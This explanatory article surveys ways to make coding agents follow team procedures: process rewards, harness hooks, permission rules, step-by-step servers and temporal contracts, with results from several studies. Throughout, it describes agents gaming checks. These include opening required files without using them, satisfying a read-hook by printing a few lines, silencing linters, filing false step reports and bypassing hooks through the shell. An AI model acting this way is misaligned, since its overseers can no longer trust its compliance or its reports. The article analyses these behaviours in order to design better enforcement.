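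Another remedy is to pay the bonus only if the final result is correct. *OpenReward* (2025) does this when training models that judge long answers with the help of search tools. Without the condition, the models searched too much, and with a reward for the result alone, they searched too little. In the example with eight runs, the condition would remove the bonus from the reader that failed:

```
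Mean reward = (3 × 1.2 + 0 + 3 × 1.0 + 0) / 8 = 0.825
Read:     0.90 − 0.825 = +0.075
Skipped:  0.75 − 0.825 = −0.075
```

Training would still favour reading, and an agent could no longer get a bonus for opening files on a task it failed. But it could open the document, ignore it, pass the tests and get the full bonus. To prevent that, the developers would have to reward some evidence that the agent used the document, such as a patch that follows a rule found only there.

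### The cost of needless steps

Rewarding preparatory steps can lead an agent to spend too long on them, even when the steps are genuine. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained an agent to edit videos, with extra rewards for good steps such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on the result. After about 30 updates, the process reward kept rising while the reward for the finished video fell. The agent hit its limit before finishing in 44.1% of runs, compared with 0.3% when only the result was rewarded.

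The solution in that experiment was to reduce the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30. The agent kept its useful habits and went back to finishing its work. Removing the process reward makes sense for habits that improve the result, because the main reward sustains them. It is riskier for a mandated step that doesn't affect the test results. In the example with eight runs, removing the bonus brings the average signal for reading back to zero, so nothing would sustain the habit.

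### A trained habit or a followed instruction?

Process rewards like those for KAT-Coder-V2.5 reinforce the same steps in every project, so they are likely to produce fixed habits, such as GPT-5.5's habit of running checks whether or not a rule requires them. Such habits would help teams whose procedures match them but do little for teams with unusual procedures.

An agent will learn to follow the instruction itself only if the reward depends on that instruction. Developers could give the agent the same task with and without the line about docs/migrations.md, and reward reading the file only when the line is there. They would also need to vary the required steps and their order so that the model couldn't learn a fixed routine. These runs are easy to check because the developers write each rule themselves and can verify the trace with a program.

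It is uncertain how well this would carry over to procedures absent from the model's training. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that most studies test trained agents in settings similar to those they were trained in. The developers of KAT-Coder-V2.5 found that a model trained in a single harness may even come to depend on that harness's tool-call format or stopping cues, so they varied the harness during training.

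The most informative test would include rules that conflict with the trained habit. For example, a team with a very slow test suite, like the opshin project's, might forbid agents to run the full suite. An agent that had learned only to test its work would run it anyway.

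## What changes when software enforces the steps?

Software outside the model can block an action until the agent has completed a required step. Blocking works well for steps that a program can recognise, but it can't make the agent do them carefully. The measured gains come from business and customer-service tasks. Coding harnesses support the same kinds of check, but no published experiment seems to show how much these checks improve a coding agent's compliance.

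The three rules in the example project need checks at different points. An agent that edits before doing the required reading can't undo the violation, so the software has to check before the edit. The agent can run the linter at any time before it finishes, so that check can wait until it tries to finish. The database rule needs a check when the agent makes the change.

### Refusing an edit until the agent has read a file

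Claude Code has a built-in check of this kind, but it covers the file the agent is about to edit, not the documents a team wants it to read first. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and older models must view a file in the current conversation before they can edit it. Since version 2.1.208, newer models can edit a file they haven't read if the read tool is available and reading the file wouldn't need the user's permission. The edit must still exactly quote the text it replaces.

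Even when the check applies, an agent can satisfy it by searching the file for one word with grep or printing its first lines with head. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar guard, which also detects whether the file has changed since the agent read it. The study kept the guard on in every comparison, so its results don't show how much the guard contributes.

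In the example project, the built-in check would make an older model look at customer_form.py before editing it, but wouldn't make any model open docs/migrations.md. The team needs a hook to enforce that. *YUL* (2026) explains that the harness runs hooks itself instead of relying on the model's judgment. When a hook blocks a tool call, the model receives the hook's message in place of the result and can try again.

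A hook for the reading rule could keep a small record:

```
After a successful read of a required document:
    add the document to the record.

Before any edit:
    if a required document is missing from the record, block the edit
    and return "Read docs/architecture.md and docs/migrations.md first."

After compaction:
    clear the record.
```

Claude Code and Codex both let users attach hooks at all three points. In Run B from the earlier trace table, the hook would block the edit at step 2, and the agent would have to read docs/migrations.md before trying again. Clearing the record after compaction makes the agent read the documents again, since the summary may have left out their contents.

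The hook guarantees only that no edit it recognises comes before the reads it recognises. If it checks only the dedicated editing tools, an agent can still change files through the shell. An agent can also delegate reading to subagents, which are helper agents with their own context windows, and it receives only their final reports. If the record doesn't distinguish between agents, the main agent could therefore edit after a subagent has done the reading, without having seen either document itself.

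### Running a check before the agent may finish

A Stop hook runs when the agent tries to end its turn. In the example project, it could run the linter itself and return any problems to the agent as the reason to continue. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* gives a similar example in which a script runs the test suite when Claude marks a task as complete and rejects the completion if the tests fail. *Codex CLI Hooks* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a Stop hook in Codex that can also make the agent continue.

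If the hook runs the linter, the agent no longer has to remember to run it. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* checks even earlier, right after each edit to a Python file, and adds the findings to the tool result. The model still has to fix the problems and might do so badly, for instance by adding a comment that makes the linter ignore a line.

Indirect evidence from coding suggests that a Stop hook would work. In the contribution-rules experiment, one message about a skipped check was usually enough to make agents run it. A Stop hook can send such a message automatically, so no user has to notice the omission.

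Claude Code lets Stop hooks extend a turn at most eight times in a row, then lets the agent finish anyway. Any tool call resets the count, so the limit mainly affects an agent that keeps replying without calling any tools. Users can raise the limit.

Adding more hooks may also distract the model. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a harness for scientific agents that runs closing checks when the model declares its work complete. During a run, the harness passes on at most one hook message per turn, because several hooks that each add a paragraph would scatter the model's attention. This reason for the limit is a design judgment, not a measured effect.

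### Letting the harness ask for approval

To enforce "Ask before changing the database", the team can write a permission rule that makes Claude Code ask the user before certain edits or commands, so the model doesn't have to raise the question. The rule covers only the paths and commands the team has listed, so a script that reaches the database another way could change it without the user being asked.

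A permission prompt is also safer than a question from the model. Claude has a tool for asking multiple-choice questions, which users can set to close after a period without an answer. Claude then proceeds on its own judgment. Permission prompts do not time out while the user is away.

### Hooks that fail without blocking anything

A team can believe that a hook enforces a rule when it doesn't. In Claude Code, a hook script can block an action by exiting with code 2. Exit code 1, the usual sign of failure on Unix systems, normally lets the action through. So does a hook that times out or has a mistyped path, unless the team has configured failures to block. In Codex, according to OpenAI, a project's hooks don't run until the user has reviewed and trusted them.

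*Rebuild Dossier* (2026) describes a system for rebuilding applications with coding agents. A weaker model read a plain-language rule, showed that it understood it, and broke it anyway. The system now has hooks that block edits to the specification and certain other files. Another hook runs the tests after each edit and records each time it fires. Earlier trials had no such record, so the absence of violations in them doesn't prove that the hooks were working.

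An agent might also be able to edit the settings file that defines a hook. Claude Code lets an administrator define hooks in managed settings, and a project's own settings can't switch those hooks off.

### Releasing one step at a time

A server can also hold the procedure and give the agent one instruction at a time. Schabert and Peters built such a server using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. The agent calls a tool to get the first step, carries it out, and reports what it did. The server then releases the next step. Each report goes into a log that a person or program can inspect.

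The server guarantees the order in which instructions reach the model. It moves to the next step when the model reports finishing the current one, so a false report could advance the process. The model also can't look ahead or use a later step to correct an earlier one.

For a coding agent, this design would also need a hook that blocks edits during the reading step. Even if the server released "Read the two documents" first and held back "Make the change", the user's request for a phone-number field would already be in the prompt, so the agent could start editing early.

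In *One Step at a Time* (October 2026), Schabert and Peters report 15,475 trials in 13 business domains, such as classifying dangerous goods and handling customer complaints. Four open models received the same written procedures, either whole in the system prompt or one step at a time. The tools were mocks that returned precomputed results. The table covers 12 of the domains. Adherence is the share of trials in which the agent called at least half of the expected tools.

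| Model | Adherence | Correct without the procedure | Grounded success | Change in raw accuracy | Cost per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 4.5% → 0.3% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 points (not significant) | $0.004 → $0.010 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 3.1% → 0.2% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 points | $0.023 → $0.058 |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 2.1% → 0.2% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 points | $0.021 → $0.045 |
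| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 2.3% → 0.2% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 points | $0.021 → $0.044 |

Adherence rose for every model, and correct answers that skipped the procedure almost disappeared. Raw accuracy (the share of answers that were correct, whether or not the agent followed the procedure) fell slightly for the three larger models. Only the smallest model clearly gained in grounded success, which counts correct answers from trials that met the adherence threshold. Most of that gain came from an increase in the share of its correct answers that followed the procedure, not from additional correct answers.

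### What replaced the shortcuts?

Answers reached without the procedure were most common in the tasks about verifying business customers, where they made up 31 to 49% of each model's correct answers. With one step at a time, their share fell to between 0 and 8%. Adding up the counts for the four models shows what happened to the rest:

| Verifying business customers (360 trials per method) | Whole procedure | One step at a time |
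|---|---|---|
| Correct, following the procedure | 147 | 175 |
| Correct, without the procedure | 112 | 3 |
| All correct answers | 259 | 178 |

The agents lost 109 answers of the second kind and gained only 28 of the first. DeepSeek V3.2 gained none, and its correct answers dropped from 73 to 35 out of 90. Schabert and Peters consider the exchange worthwhile because a company can audit the answers that remain, which is a fair position in a regulated business. But a careful procedure should usually produce the correct answer, so the drop also suggests that some answers were easy to guess, or that the procedure or the mock tools misled the agents.

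The effect also varied widely by domain. Step-by-step delivery raised grounded success by an average of 39.8 points for detecting faked web traffic, but lowered it by 21.6 points for classifying videos and by 14.0 points for one version of a task about detecting referral fraud. Schabert and Peters attribute these losses to branching procedures, where an agent may need to see later steps to choose correctly at the current one.

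Step-by-step delivery cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much per trial, mainly because each new step resends the conversation so far. Caching the repeated text would reduce the extra cost, but the experiment didn't use caching.

The improvement in adherence also depends on the lenient threshold. With a stricter threshold that required every expected tool, Schabert and Peters found that adherence declined for GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5.

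The experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from enforcement itself. Delivering one step at a time also gave the model shorter instructions, and the server added advice about how to handle each step. A version in which the agent received single steps but could request any of them would help separate these effects.

### How much did clearer writing help?

Before the main experiment, Schabert and Peters tested DeepSeek V3.2 on differently written procedures. The formal version used keywords from internet standards, where MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD a recommendation and MAY an option. These are the results for 12 domains:

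| Version of the procedure | Correct answers | Correct answers following the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 60.8% | 60.6% |
| Plain text with tool information | 61.5% | 61.2% |
| Formal, whole procedure in the prompt | 82.6% | 78.4% |
| Formal, one step at a time | 78.0% | 77.8% |

For this model, rewriting the steps formally raised grounded success by 17.8 points. Having a server then release those steps one at a time changed it by less than one point.

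In early tests, adding only the keywords made almost no difference. The successful version also named the exact tool for each step, gave thresholds for decisions, and explained what to do in unusual cases. So a team probably won't gain much by changing "read the migration guide" to "you MUST read the migration guide".

The clearer procedure also raised the share of correct answers that DeepSeek V3.2 reached by skipping the procedure, from 0.3% to 5.1%, probably because the explicit thresholds let the model work out an answer without calling the tools.

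### Blocking violations with temporal contracts

A temporal contract applies an ordering rule, like the formal rules used to check traces, while the agent is still working. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a system in which each contract has an assumption about what the agent's environment will provide and a guarantee that the agent must keep. For example, if a policy service provides valid authorisation, the agent must stay within the authorised refund limit.

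Before each tool call, a program checks whether the call would permanently break a guarantee. If so, it blocks the call and returns a reason, such as the need to check the refund policy first. Some duties can wait, such as sending a confirmation after a refund. The program tracks these and reminds the agent at the end of any that remain. In the example, it would block a call that broke the reading rule, and it would remind the agent at the end if the linter rule was still unmet.

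Xiao and colleagues compared contracts with two alternatives on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven domains. (This isn't the SOP-Bench collection that Schabert and Peters used.) The customer requests something the policy permits in some tasks and something it forbids in others. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and was tested on 40 tasks per domain.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
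|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| Temporal contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The second model blocked nearly every forbidden task, but it also blocked so many legitimate actions that the agent completed only a quarter of the permitted tasks. Putting the procedure in the prompt also reduced the number of permitted tasks completed, but by less. Contracts prevented about as many violations as the second model with almost no loss of permitted work.

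Contracts helped more as the number of rules grew. In tasks with one or two constraints, the prompted agent completed 87% of permitted tasks and the agent with contracts completed 78%. Both blocked every forbidden task. With ten or more constraints, the prompted agent completed only 18% of permitted tasks, while the agent with contracts completed all of them. A project with three rules may therefore gain less from contracts than the averages suggest.

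With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the share of forbidden tasks blocked fell from 94% to 45% for prompting but stayed at 98% for contracts. However, the agent with contracts completed only 68% of permitted tasks, down from 90%, because contracts block wrong actions without providing the right ones. Even with the stronger model, the agent in the healthcare tasks sometimes didn't try again after a block message, although it had the chance.

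In another test, Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs from 23 models, and the contracts caught about 75% of the runs that broke a policy. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, they caught only 55%. False alarms were rare, at under 1% of compliant runs for 19 of the models. The researchers attribute the misses to rules that the contracts don't cover. The 98% in the live test therefore doesn't mean that contracts will catch 98% of violations elsewhere.

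Two of the three authors list an affiliation with Sponsio Labs, and their code grew out of that company's software, so an independent test would be useful. The method may also be hard to transfer to coding. A program can easily recognise a refund when a customer-service agent issues it through one named tool, but a coding agent can change a database through a migration file, a shell command or a script it has just written.

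### When should the agent decide?

Unlike an instruction in a context file, a hook that enforces a step can't be removed by compaction or weakened by a long session, and it applies the same rule whichever model the team uses. The case for leaving a step to the agent's judgment depends mostly on whether the procedure is right and whether software can recognise the step.

If a procedure contains a mistake, enforcement makes the agent repeat it. In a pilot for *One Step at a Time*, the customer-service procedure led the agent to check whether a case needed escalation before checking whether it was already resolved. Accuracy was 14 points lower with step-by-step delivery than with the whole procedure in the prompt. Enforcement also made the mistake easier to find, because it showed up in the step records. After a second agent reordered the instructions, the gap shrank to 4 points.

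The example project could have a similar problem if someone deleted docs/migrations.md. Outdated instructions are common, and an agent with only the line in AGENTS.md can report the missing file and continue. With the reading hook in place, the agent couldn't read the file, so the hook would block every edit until a person fixed the problem. A team that enforces a step therefore has to maintain the check along with the procedure.

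Some steps can't be checked mechanically. A program can verify that the agent opened docs/architecture.md, but not that the new field suits the architecture. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their contracts enforce only what tool calls reveal. When a rule is clear but has no reliable check, TellOnce keeps it in the prompt as guidance.

*StateM* (2026), a system for command-line agents, divides a procedure into stages. It checks the moves between stages but lets the agent choose how to work within each one. In the example project, the software could control the moves from reading to editing and from editing to finishing, and leave the agent free to decide which other files to read and how to build the form field.

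The reading stage would remain the hardest to enforce well. An agent can satisfy a simple hook by printing a few lines of each document, as Claude did when a user's hook told it to reread a rule file. A stricter check, modeled on the step reports that Schabert and Peters used, would require the agent to write down which migration rules apply to the phone-number field before making its first edit. A reviewer could compare that note with the document and the patch. But the agent might write a plausible note after reading only the opening lines, so the check would depend on someone reading the note.
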